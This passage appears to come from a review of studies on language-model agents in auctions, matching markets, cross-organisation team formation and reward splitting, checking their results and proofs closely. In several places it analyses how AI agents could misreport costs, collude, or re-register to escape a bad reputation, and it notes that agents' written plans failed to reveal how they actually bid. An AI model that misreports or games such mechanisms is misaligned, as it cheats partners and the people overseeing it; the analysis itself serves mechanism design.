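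Zhu and colleagues measured ranking error as the share of school pairs in the wrong order, out of the six pairs that four schools form. The error averaged 4.2% across the four models. GPT-4o and Gemma bid worst in the auction but ranked schools best, so honest play in one mechanism did not predict honest play in the other.

Deferred acceptance has an obviously strategy-proof version for some sets of priorities, including these, where every school puts A and B ahead of C and D. It asks students one question at a time. A has the top priority at w and y. It says no when asked whether w is its favorite, then says yes to y and gets the place immediately. B now has the top priority at every remaining school and picks x. C says it prefers w to z and gets w, which leaves z for D.

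The recorded error in this version was zero for all four models, but that doesn't prove they answered truthfully. The software compared the order in which a student chose schools with the student's true ranking. Each student in the example chooses at most one school, and a single school can't be out of order. The software would have recorded zero even if A had wrongly called w its favorite and been sent there.

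Zhu and colleagues found errors in 16 of Claude's 194 decisions, 3 of Gemma's 210, and none of the other two models' decisions. In 13 of its 16 errors, Claude turned down its most preferred school. The prompt may have encouraged this by saying that a rejected school "remains available", although another student could take it before the next question. An error rate per decision can't be compared with a share of misordered pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking step by step improves matching as it improves auctions.

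### Prompts that helped and prompts that hurt

A platform can't always change how agents submit their reports, so Zhu and colleagues also tested changing only the instructions, adding text to them while keeping the sealed bid and the full ranking. The table shows averages over the four models.

| Added text | Average bid error (dollars) | School pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.67 | 4.2% |
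| Why honesty is safe | −1.53 | 0.2% |
| The possible outcomes, laid out in order | −1.13 | 1.7% |
| Plan for one rejection | not tested | 7.8% |
| Plan for two rejections | not tested | 5.1% |
| Consider what the others will do | −3.04 | 5.1% |
| Consider what the others expect of you | −3.47 | 9.1% |
| Be averse to risk | −4.71 | 18.8% |

In the most effective text for matching, students read, "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate." This is why honesty is safe in the example above. In the auction version, bidders read that a bid determines whether they win, not how much they pay.

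The harmful prompts made models consider things that don't affect which report is best. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't recognize a mechanism as strategy-proof uses this extra material to reason its way to a dishonest answer. The effect was largest for Gemma, whose matching error rose from 2.6% to 14.3% when it had to consider what others expected of it. Attitudes to risk are also irrelevant here, because an honest bid is never worse than another bid, however cautious the bidder is. An owner who tells an agent to be careful with money could therefore cause it to lose auctions it should have won.

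One prompt about other bidders did help. It included a statement that all bidders were rational and knew the others were too, and a question about whether all rational bidders would converge on one strategy. The average absolute bid error fell from $3.16 to $2.13, perhaps because the question suggests a single right answer.

The evidence that the two auction prompts help is moderate. Both improved bidding in all four models, and both effects were statistically significant as planned comparisons (p = 0.015 and p = 0.017). The effects narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after correction for all twenty prompts the researchers tried.

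### Better bids without better explanations

The model wrote a short plan before every auction decision. Zhu and colleagues searched these plans for signs that the model understood the rules, such as a correct statement of what the winner pays. For this analysis, they measured how far bids were off, regardless of whether they were too high or too low.

Explaining why honesty is safe cut the average error from 3.20 to 1.95 dollars, yet none of the 600 plans written under that prompt repeated the explanation. Laying out the possible outcomes cut the error to 1.29 dollars, but the share of plans that mentioned the second price stayed at 33%. A prompt to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed worst cases from 2% to 43%, but barely reduced the average error, from 3.24 to 3.07 dollars.

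Part of this gap may come from the measurements, because the prompt set a 50-word limit and a keyword search misses paraphrases. But when another language model read a sample of the plans using a broader definition, it found that only 2.7% gave a reason why honest bidding is safe. The plans were still closely tied to behavior. When a plan named a dollar amount, the bid almost always matched it.

The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which is sensible in a first-price auction but pointless when a rival's bid sets the price. GPT-4o's plans were to bid below value in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions, where the equilibrium bid is above value. It seems to have used the same approach in all three formats. A platform that checked for honest bidding by reading agents' explanations would have missed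 the prompts that worked and approved one that didn't.

### More capable models and a misleading description

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard description, these models' bids were off by 3 cents on average, compared with 3.20 dollars for the older models, so the prompts that had helped the older models had almost nothing left to correct. A formal proof that honest bidding is a dominant strategy was the main argument in 55% of GPT-5's plans, 43% of Sonnet 5's, 36% of GPT-5 mini's and 12% of Gemini's.

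Large errors appeared when the same auction was reworded to say that the highest rival bid sets a "price to win", which the bidder pays if it bids more. Sonnet 5 had been bidding its exact value, but its average error rose to 8.70 dollars. Gemini's rose from 0.12 to 2.24 dollars, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. In 145 plans, Sonnet 5 mistook the rules for those of a first-price auction and correctly derived that auction's equilibrium, in which each of three bidders offers two-thirds of its value. The older models' average error hardly changed with this wording, rising from 3.20 to 3.55 dollars.

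### Comparing models with people

People also misreport in strategy-proof mechanisms. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) compared people with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places. They used five sets of preferences, described the market as one for jobs, high schools or nurseries, and ran every combination 100 times. Each agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies easiest to find. A report counted as truthful only if the whole ranking matched the agent's true preferences.

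| Mechanism | Honesty dominant for applicants? | Truthful models | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | mostly 70–90% (Gemini) | 56–96% |

The efficiency-adjusted version identifies applicants who were tentatively accepted somewhere, caused someone else to be rejected there, and were later rejected themselves. It deletes those fruitless applications and runs the procedure again, which can give applicants better places but lets some gain by lying. In random serial dictatorship, applicants choose in a random order. In top trading cycles, they trade priorities.

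Models were more truthful under ordinary deferred acceptance than under the adjusted version, as theory predicts, whereas people were more truthful under the adjusted version. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that matching theory describes language models better than it describes people. Their comparison is strongest for these two mechanisms, because they took the instructions and some of the preferences from an experiment with people by Claudia Cerrone, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Onur Kesten. Top trading cycles is an exception to their conclusion. It is strategy-proof and the adjusted mechanism is not, yet Gemini was less truthful under it, and people in some experiments were at least as truthful as Gemini. Lying under the adjusted mechanism often left models with a worse place.

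Deferred acceptance also did better than free conversation at producing stable matchings, in which no applicant and employer or school would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. It produced a stable matching in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When the agents instead negotiated in plain language with randomly assigned partners, they reached one in no more than 60% of trials in any setting.

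Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ask instead whether the auctions that people find hard are also hard for models. They had access only to published averages for the human bidders, so they simulated bids to match them. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average correct bid. In the last two columns, the bidders' values are related because they share a common component. A dash means fewer than 30 usable bids.

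| Bidders | First-price | Second-price | Second-price, related values | Clock, related values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8 | 5.6 | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 | 8.0 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.2 | 54.9 | 53.1 | – |

GPT-4o and people agreed on which of two formats was harder in eight of ten comparisons, counting a second version of the clock. But about 92% of people's untruthful bids in the second-price auction were too high, while 81% of GPT-4o's inaccurate bids were too low. GPT-5 mini made too few errors for its ordering to be meaningful, and Llama's ordering was the reverse of people's. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend using models like GPT-4o to screen auctions meant for people. A designer who expects AI bidders would need to test the models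 that will bid, since neither the size nor the direction of the errors carries over.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how truthfulness is measured. When only exact bids count as truthful, Llama 4 Scout scores 30 out of 30 in Albayaydh and Zhao's tests and Llama 3.1 8B scores 1 out of 30. But the smaller model's bids for an item worth 90 were only 0.93 too low on average, with a standard deviation of 5.43. Its typical error was thus about 6% of the value, less than GPT-4o's 8.7% in the table above. Scout's perfect score covers only one case, repeated 30 times, because Albayaydh and Zhao report only winning bids and the winner's value was always 90.

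The matching results are also closer than they look. Zhu and colleagues' older models put 4.2% of pairs in the wrong order. Depending on how those mistakes were spread across rankings, between 75% and 96% of the rankings were entirely truthful, a range that includes the 95% Hoshino and colleagues found for newer models.

In the auctions, the model's generation explains most of the remaining difference. Under the same rules and instructions, GPT-4o underbids by several dollars and GPT-5 doesn't. Extended reasoning isn't always necessary for truthful bidding, since Hoshino and colleagues switched it off for GPT-5.2. Age alone is a poor guide, however, since Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku came out within a few months of each other, but Claude's error in the ordinary second-price auction was three times Gemini's.

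Wording can change the result even with the same model and rules, as Sonnet 5's reaction to the "price to win" showed. When Shah and colleagues told bidders to treat a sealed bid as the price at which they would drop out of a rising-price auction, GPT-4o's error fell from 11.8% to 6.2%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. Zhu and colleagues' experiment used the same payment rule as Shah and colleagues' and involved several of the same researchers, yet Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly planned to bid below its value in the former and mostly bid above it in the latter. In the matching study, calling the market a job market lowered truth-telling by about 4 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.2 accounted for most of the visible drop.

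Models may also recognize these mechanisms from textbooks. Hoshino and colleagues left the mechanisms' names out of the prompts, but the models named them anyway and recalled the dominant strategies. Sonnet 5's mistake fits this explanation, because it appeared when the new wording removed the phrase "second-highest" and the model used another standard formula. GPT-5 mini was nearly perfect in the auctions above but was off by 15% to 30% in common-value auctions, where the item is worth the same unknown amount to everyone and winning suggests that the bidder's own estimate was too high. That result could equally reflect a harder calculation. Testing models on a newly invented strategy-proof mechanism would help separate knowledge from reasoning, but none of these studies does so. This matters for markets like IEMAS, whose rules a model is unlikely to have seen in a textbook.

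Parsing errors explain some odd results, and several made capable models look worse than they were. Misread bids, for example, at first made Scout seem untruthful. An early version of Zhu and colleagues' software matched clock exits to the wrong bidders, which exaggerated the newer models' errors about tenfold. Their keyword search also counted GPT-5's arguments against bidding below value as plans to do so. Such errors can't explain the older models' low bids, because those models submitted the amounts they had planned. In Shah and colleagues' clock auctions, GPT-5 mini stated the dominant strategy but never completed the step-by-step questions, so the researchers recorded no bids for it. If a real market counted every reply other than "stay" as an exit, an agent that answered this way would drop out at the first price.

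## Forming a team across organisations: the Internet of Agentic AI

An auction or a matching procedure assigns agents to jobs that are already defined. A workflow that crosses several companies first needs a team, and the company with the task may not know who could join. *Internet of Agentic AI* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) proposes an algorithm that searches a network for agents with the right skills and checks that the reward would cover everyone's costs. Yang and Zhu call the resulting teams incentive compatible, but their condition doesn't test whether an agent would report its costs truthfully.

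### Searching outward for missing skills

The network is made up of nodes, such as a clinic's computer or a company's cloud service. Each node hosts one or more agents, and each agent has a set of capabilities. A task is a list of required capabilities, with the number of agents needed for each. If a node's own agents can't cover the list, the node looks for a coalition, which is a set of nodes, including itself, whose agents can cover it together.

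The search begins with the nodes one link, or hop, away. The algorithm lists the coalitions it could form with them and tests each one. If any pass, it picks the one that needs the least total effort and stops. Otherwise it widens the search to two hops, then three, up to a set limit. A coalition passes if it meets six conditions:

1. Its agents have all the required capabilities, in the required numbers.
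2. Every step of the workflow can go to an agent with the capability it needs.
3. The steps together produce a well-defined result.
4. The reward for that result is finite and not negative.
5. The reward covers the members' total costs of work and communication.
6. The reward can be divided so that each member's share covers its own costs.

Yang and Zhu call the sixth condition incentive compatibility, but it follows from the fifth. If the reward covers the total costs, the coalition can repay each member's costs and share out the rest, whereas a smaller reward would leave at least one member's costs uncovered however it was divided.

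Stopping at the first distance that yields a workable coalition saves work, because each extra node in range doubles the number of possible coalitions, and 20 nodes already allow more than a million. But the search would stop at a coalition that needs 8 units of effort even if one that needs only 4 were one hop further out.

### A patient's case in a simulated network

Yang and Zhu illustrate the idea with a small clinic that has a patient with unclear symptoms. The clinic's agents digitize the forms, an imaging center reads the scans, a specialist hospital suggests a diagnosis, an insurer checks coverage and drug interactions, and a telehealth provider explains the result to the patient. An early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so the model multiplies the reliability of the steps. If $u_i$ is the effort at node $i$, the quality of the outcome $O$ and the reward $R$ are

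$$O = \prod_i \alpha_i\left(1-e^{-\rho_i u_i}\right), \qquad R = \beta \log(1+O).$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the node's maximum reliability, $\rho_i$ is how quickly effort improves it, and $\beta$ scales the reward. With $\alpha$ and $\rho$ both equal to 1, two units of effort make a step 86% reliable, and five such steps give an outcome of 0.48. Four units per step raise the outcome to 0.91. Costs rise faster than effort because the model adds a delay penalty that grows with the square of the effort.

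The simulation has 40 nodes with random links, and each node has a random selection of the five capabilities. The search starts from node 0, where the task begins, and finds a suitable coalition of nodes 0, 20 and 22 at two hops. Node 0 handles the forms and the consultation, node 20 the scans and the diagnosis, and node 22 the insurance check. Their total cost is 4.51 and the reward is 8.25, in the model's own units, leaving a surplus of 3.74. In further runs, giving each agent more capabilities made the coalitions smaller and brought them closer to the starting node. The nodes are sets of random numbers, so the simulation tests the search and not how well AI agents would handle a patient.

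The simulation also picks the coalition with the lowest cost, although the formal definition requires the least effort. The two rules can select different coalitions, since two units of effort at 3 each cost more than four units at 1 each. Neither rule maximizes social welfare. A coalition with a cost of 5.50 and a reward of 10 would produce a surplus of 4.50, but the search would choose the one with a surplus of 3.74.

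### A false cost that passes every test

In the general model, a coalition is incentive compatible if each member earns at least as much by staying as it could get elsewhere. Yang and Zhu assume that there is only one task at a time, so a node that stays out earns zero. The condition then reduces to individual rationality, meaning that no member loses by taking part. They leave competing tasks to future work.

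The algorithm takes the nodes' costs as known. If node 20 overstated its cost by 3, the reported total would be 7.51, still below the reward of 8.25. If the members split any surplus equally, each gains about 1.25 with honest reports. After the lie, the apparent surplus falls to 0.74, or 0.25 each, but node 20 also keeps the extra 3, so its gain rises to 3.25 at its partners' expense. The lie fails only if it makes another coalition look cheaper, so competition from other teams, not the budget test, limits exaggeration.

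VCG payments would remove the reason to lie about costs, but the reward might not cover them. Suppose every suitable team would earn 8.25, and the cheapest team costs 4.51. If the cheapest team without node 20 costs 7, as does the cheapest without node 22, these two nodes would each receive their cost plus 2.49 (7 − 4.51). With node 0's costs, the payments would total 9.49, which is more than the reward. The search would also have to find the cheapest team every time, which isn't guaranteed if it stops at the first successful distance. A node paid for its reported cost could still do less work than it agreed to, since effort is hidden.

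### Teams that nobody wants to leave

Setting the alternative to zero also leaves out the possibility that a member would prefer a different team. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, study this choice as a hedonic game, in which each agent cares only about who is in its own coalition. The agents divide into coalitions, which can have a single member. The division is Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another coalition or work alone. It is individually stable if every move that would benefit an agent would hurt someone in the coalition it joins. It is core-stable if no group of agents would all prefer to leave and form their own coalition.

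In the model, a coalition's value is its best member's score on each skill, averaged over the skills, minus a coordination cost of $0.15k^{1.3}$ for $k$ members. The members share this value equally. Under these rules, there may be no stable way to divide the agents into coalitions. For example, if a strong agent scores 1 on the only skill and a weak one scores 0.4, they get 0.85 and 0.25 alone. Together they get about 0.32 each, so the weak agent wants to join and the strong one wants to leave. If the strong agent could refuse a partner, staying apart would be individually stable.

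Guo and colleagues prove that agents reach a Nash-stable division under three main assumptions:

- Any two different payoffs for an agent are at least $\delta$ apart.
- An agent always recognizes the better of two coalitions when their payoffs differ by more than $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is less than $\delta/2$, and gives the same answer each time.
- Every move that benefits the agent making it also raises the total value of all coalitions.

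The proof that the moves end depends mostly on the last assumption. If agents move one at a time and every move raises the total, no division can occur twice, and since there are only finitely many divisions, the moves must end. The theorem also gives a maximum number of rounds, but the proof of that part has a gap. It requires each move to raise the total by some minimum amount, while the assumptions guarantee only that the total rises.

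The models in the experiment don't meet these conditions. Guo and colleagues estimate $\delta$ at 0.08, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.04, but they measure it at 0.14 to 0.22. Even the 0.08 estimate seems too high, because one GPT-4 agent's payoffs in two different pairs differ by only about 0.003 when calculated from their published skill scores.

The experiment had six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. In each episode, the agents formed teams to answer a question, with up to 30 rounds to settle. The researchers ran 2,400 episodes, 400 for each method in the table. "Consistency" is how often an agent gave the same preference when asked again. Coalition-of-Thought is a prompt instructing the model to compare skills, gaps, likely results and coordination costs before choosing.

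| How agents chose | Stable episodes | Consistency | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% | – | 0.58 |
| Highest immediate payoff | 52.1% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Majority of several reasoned answers | 62.7% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

With the same prompt, stability fell from 82.3% for four agents to 57.2% for ten. Teams made up only of Claude agents were more stable than mixed teams (81.2%) but less accurate (0.74).

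The experiment measured stability by asking each agent whether it would rather move, so a model that always answered "stay" would make every division stable. Under the value formula and the published skill scores, however, each of the six agents would get at least 0.51 alone and less than 0.20 in any team. The only Nash-stable division is therefore six agents working separately, and agents that always took the highest payoff should reach it every time. Yet the reported stability rate for that method is 52.1%, and the average coalition under Coalition-of-Thought had 2.1 members. The prompt made the models more consistent, and accuracy rose with it, but the experiment doesn't show that the teams served their members' interests as the formula defines them.

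Guo and colleagues also assume that agents state their preferences truthfully, and they themselves estimated the agents' skills with benchmark questions. Their model includes the alternatives that Yang and Zhu leave out, but it has no way to get honest reports from agents whose costs and skills are private.

### Contracts that turn claims into bets

An older mechanism, from Csóka's *Efficient Teamwork* (first posted in 2006, last revised in 2018), handles private costs, hidden effort and luck together. Each agent proposes a contract in which its pay depends on its messages and results. The buyer then chooses the set of contracts and the plan that give her the highest guaranteed payoff, assuming that the agents she hires might say anything, deliver any result and conspire against her.

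Because of this rule, an agent has to back its claims with money. Suppose early delivery is worth 10 dollars more to the buyer than late delivery, and an agent with a 50% chance of finishing early wants 20 dollars on average. If it asks for a flat 20, the buyer ignores the 50% chance and treats the offer as late delivery for 20. If it asks for 25 when early and 15 when late, it still averages 20, but the buyer is equally well off in both cases, so the offer is as good to her as late delivery for 15. The agent could make a more attractive offer by pretending its chance was 90% and asking for 21 when early and 11 when late, but it would then average only 16.

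The same kind of bet also works when the buyer cannot observe an agent's effort. One of Csóka's agents can work cheaply, at a cost of 3 with a 60% chance of success, or carefully, at a cost of 4 with a 70% chance. Its contract lets the buyer choose how much more it earns for success than for failure. If success is worth 20 to her, she asks for careful work and sets the difference at 20. An agent that secretly works cheaply then saves 1 but loses 2 in expected pay (0.1 × 20). If success were worth less than 10, the agent would gain by working cheaply, but cheap work would then also be better for the group.

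Csóka's main example has two tasks that are worth 20 if both succeed and nothing otherwise. Either agent A or agent B can do the first task, and each is certain to succeed. A's cost is 5. B's is 6, but B can cancel for free at time 2. Either agent C or agent D can do the second task, each with a 50% chance of success. C pays 1 to start and learns the result at time 3, while D pays 2 to start and learns the result at time 1. Each pays 2 more if it succeeds.

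| Team | Expected value | Expected cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| A and D | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| B and C | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| B and D | 10 | 6 | 4 |

B and D each cost more than their rivals for a completed task, but they make the best team because B can cancel when D fails. A list of capabilities and prices, like the one in Yang and Zhu's search, would not show this.

Suppose each agent asks for an average profit of 1. B asks for 7 if the buyer tells it to start and 1 if she doesn't. D lets her name a stake $x$ and asks for $5+x$ if it succeeds and $3-x$ if it fails. D has a 50% chance of success, so the stake doesn't change its average pay. The buyer picks $x = 6$, which makes her own gain the same whether D succeeds or fails.

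| D's task | Paid to B | Paid to D | Buyer's gain | B's gain | D's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 7 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Fails | 1 | −3 | 2 | 1 | −5 |

D alone bears the risk from its task, and B doesn't have to trust D's estimate. If D's real chance were 40%, D would lose 0.2 on average instead of earning 1.

### What the contracts guarantee and what they require

In this first-price version, agents still ask for more than their costs, and only competition limits their profits. Csóka proves that the mechanism selects and runs the best team when competition is perfect, or when the agents know one another's starting abilities and costs, even if the buyer doesn't. In *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism*, Csóka (2026) expects it to work reasonably well under ordinary competition too, by analogy with first-price auctions for bundles of tasks,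 but has no general proof.

A second-price version gives agents a reason to ask only for their costs. It pays each winner an extra amount equal to what the winner's offer adds to the buyer's guaranteed payoff. In the example, B and D would each receive 1 extra, because removing either one reduces what the best team produces from 4 to 3. This version is efficient in equilibrium if the buyer's valuation is fixed. But colluding agents can exploit it, and the extra payments can leave the buyer worse off than if she had hired nobody, much like the VCG payments for nodes 20 and 22.

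A stronger result holds for the work itself, once the team is fixed and its members have made truthful offers. Each agent can guarantee itself a certain expected payoff by being honest, whatever the others do, and the guarantees of the agents and the buyer add up to the highest total the project can produce. A group therefore can't raise its combined expected payoff by lying, because the others keep their guarantees, which leaves the group at most what its members could guarantee themselves by being honest.

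Csóka illustrates this with a simpler decision. Three agents must accept or reject a change that will bring each either a gain of 10 or a loss of 6, with equal probability. The best policy is to accept when at least two would gain, which produces a total of 9 on average. The mechanism processes the agents' reports one at a time. If a report raises what another agent can expect, that agent pays the reporter the difference, and if the report lowers it, the reporter pays compensation. Honesty then guarantees each agent an average of 3, so two colluders can't average more than 6 together, the same as they get by being honest. The balanced mechanism of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet lacks this protection. If one colluder would lose from the change and the other would gain, both can claim to gain. Their joint payoff then rises from 1 to 6 if the third agent reports a loss, and from 3 to 4 if it reports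 a gain.

The exact result assumes that agents care only about average profit and that each agent's new private information is independent of what the others already know. Agents that run on the same language model could easily break the second assumption, because they may fail on the same cases.

To make a truthful offer under these contracts, an agent has to know every option it will have, what each costs, the chance of each outcome and when it will find out. A model that forecast its costs and chances as poorly as those in MarketBench would make bad offers and lose money. Agents also need enough capital to absorb bad luck, since D has to pay 3 after an honest failure, on top of the 2 it has already spent. Csóka notes that the stakes matter less when a project consists of many small risks, and suggests adjustments for agents that dislike risk, can't pay large penalties or don't know their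 abilities exactly. The buyer has to be able to verify results and compare every possible combination of offers and plans.

### Reputation on a shared ledger

Reputation asks less of agents, because they don't have to describe their work in advance. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, keep agents' records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite. An agent registers its skills there, and programs on the ledger assign tasks according to skills, reputation and current workload. After each task, the agent's reputation $\rho$ moves towards its score $S$ for quality and speed:

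$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \lambda\rho + (1-\lambda)S .$$

A value of $\lambda$ close to 1 makes reputation change slowly. An agent that does poor work loses some future jobs, so its incentive to do good work depends on how much it values those jobs. The ledger can prove who submitted a record and that nobody has altered it since, but someone still has to score the work fairly.

Qi and colleagues simulated 20 agents over 50 rounds, with five household tasks per round. The success rate rose from 80.15% in the first round to 94.49% in the last, and average quality rose from 0.75 to 0.89. But the agents' reputations, which all started at 0.5, finished close together, between 0.43 and 0.56. If the assignment formula gives reputation a weight of 1, the agent with the best reputation is only about 14% more likely to get a task than an otherwise identical agent with the worst.

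The simulation also can't show whether the system deters false claims, because it describes no agents that misreport. It also draws each success or failure from a formula that uses the same declared skills as the assignment rule, so claiming a skill, even falsely, would make an agent more likely to succeed. Qi and colleagues argue that agents have no reason to exaggerate because the utility formula penalizes missing skills. But that penalty also depends on the recorded skills, so a false claim reduces it and improves the agent's chance of getting the task, until bad results lower the recorded skill.

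An agent may also be able to escape a bad record by registering again, because the registration program checks only that an address is new and that the form and cryptographic key are valid. If newcomers still started at 0.5, an agent whose reputation had fallen to 0.43 could return under a new key with a higher score.

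## Splitting a team's reward: Shapley-Coop

Once a team has done its work, its members have to divide what they earned. The search algorithm in the previous section requires only that each member's share cover its costs, which leaves many possible splits. In Shapley-Coop, language-model agents negotiate their shares using the Shapley value, a standard measure of what each member contributes.

### The Shapley value and the core

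Suppose agent A can earn 12 dollars with the help of either B or C. Any group without A earns nothing, and so does A alone. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed giving each agent the average amount it adds when the agents join one at a time, taken over all possible orders.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
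| B, A, C | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 2 | 2 |

In general, if $v(S)$ is what group $S$ can earn and $P_i$ is the set of agents that join before agent $i$, the Shapley value of $i$ among $n$ agents is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\big].$$

This split always hands out the whole reward. It pays interchangeable agents equally and gives nothing to an agent that never adds anything.

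A team may still break up under the Shapley split. A and B receive 10 dollars between them but could earn 12 without C. A split is in the core if no group could earn more by leaving. To be in the core here, a split must give A and B at least 12 dollars together, which leaves nothing for C, and must also give A and C at least 12, which leaves nothing for B. The only split in the core therefore gives all 12 dollars to A.

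*Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) uses the same example to show that B and C gain by merging. If they pose as a single agent, A and that agent need each other, so each has a Shapley value of 6. B and C then share 6 dollars instead of 4.

Shapley proved in 1971 that his split is in the core whenever agents add more to larger groups. Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, points out that the opposite is often true of AI teams, since a second agent checking the work usually adds less than the first. In those cases, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a Shapley split will keep the team together.

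### How the agents negotiate

Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Coop*, presented the workflow at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents exchange messages in fixed forms to propose an action, propose a payment with a reason, or answer a proposal. Before and during the work, each agent takes three steps:

1. It makes a rough guess at what the team could earn if everyone cooperated.
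2. It judges whether its planned action would help or harm the others, without putting a number on the effect.
3. It asks for payment if the action would help and offers compensation if it would harm. The others agree, refuse or make a counter-offer.

When the task is over, the agents settle the final shares:

1. Each agent adds up the rewards that all the agents received.
2. It estimates its own contribution, which is that total minus what the others would have earned without it.
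3. It converts this into a Shapley value and argues for a matching share until the team agrees.

The published formula for the conversion doesn't produce a Shapley value. It averages over all possible groups but uses the agent's contribution to the full team every time, so the average equals that contribution. If two agents need each other to earn 12 dollars, the formula gives 12 dollars to each, and they then have to negotiate over claims that total twice the available money.

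Calculating the Shapley value correctly requires knowing what every possible group would have earned. Four agents can form 15 groups, and a finished task shows the earnings of only one. A developer who can rerun the task can learn more. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a training method that masks one agent's part in a recorded run and measures how much the result suffers. But this measures only the agent's contribution to the full team.

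### Two games and a software company

Hua and colleagues compared the full workflow with three simpler arrangements: agents that didn't negotiate, agents that negotiated without Shapley reasoning, and agents that used only the steps before and during the work. They ran the first game on DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and don't name a model for the other tests.

In that game, the Escape Room, one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. If both make the same choice, each loses 1. Success is worth 9 in total, so the Shapley split is 4.5 each, and the agent that leaves should give the other 5.5. The agents consistently failed without negotiation and occasionally succeeded with plain negotiation. The early steps of the workflow alone produced cooperation, but often let the first agent to reach an agreement take too much. The full workflow led to nearly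 equal payoffs. The game is a mild test of self-interest, because an agent whose partner chooses the door loses 1 whether it pulls the lever or not.

Raid Battle is a harder game in which four heroes have ten turns to defeat a boss. A fireball damages the boss and earns its user 2 points. Healing a teammate or drawing the boss's attack ("taunting") earns only 0.5 points, although the team needs both. A team that wins also shares a prize, which is larger if it wins quickly and loses no heroes.

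The table uses the published figures for three runs at each level. The share columns give the average distance, in percentage points, from the shares that Hua and colleagues considered correct. The equal split is added for comparison.

| Boss's health | Runs with enough damage to win, plain negotiation | Runs with enough damage to win, full workflow | Error in shares, equal split | Error in shares, early steps only | Error in shares, full workflow |
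|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 2,500 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 3,000 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The workflow clearly improved play, at least in these few runs. At the easiest level, the heroes taunted 17 times in three runs, compared with once under plain negotiation. The evidence that it divides rewards fairly is weaker. At two levels, giving everyone 25% would have come closer to the "correct" shares than the early steps did, and at one level it would have come almost as close as the full workflow.

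Those correct shares match each hero's total damage, healing and blocked damage divided by the team's total, so they aren't Shapley values either. In one run at the hardest level, the first hero dealt 996 damage and blocked 600, which is 27.03% of the team's 5,904, exactly the published share. A Shapley value would depend on how the team would have done without that hero. If the team needed all four heroes to win, each would deserve a quarter of the prize, however much damage it did.

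The last test used ChatDev, a simulated software company where agents play roles such as chief executive and programmer. The agents built a body-mass calculator and a painting app, then negotiated their shares. Hua and colleagues compared the shares with a project-management formula that counts code, decisions, documents and fixes. Seven of the twelve shares fell within the formula's ranges, some of which were wide. The largest error was in the calculator project, where the chief technology officer received 25% for two decisions, while the formula gave at most 11.7%. The programmer, who wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code, also received 25%.

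This test had no baselines. The negotiation over the painting app suggests that persuasion affected the split. The chief product officer asked for 25% and got 20%, even though the formula's upper limit was 16.3%. The chief executive asked for 20% and got 5%.

### Fair shares and false reports

Paying agents for their contributions can encourage effort. In the first section's example, two agents shared their proceeds equally, so each received only half of the 4 dollars that its own care added. Under the Shapley value, each agent would receive all 4 dollars, because the gain from its care doesn't depend on what the other agent does. Care would then be worth its cost of 3 dollars. But this works only if someone can tell which agent produced the gain.

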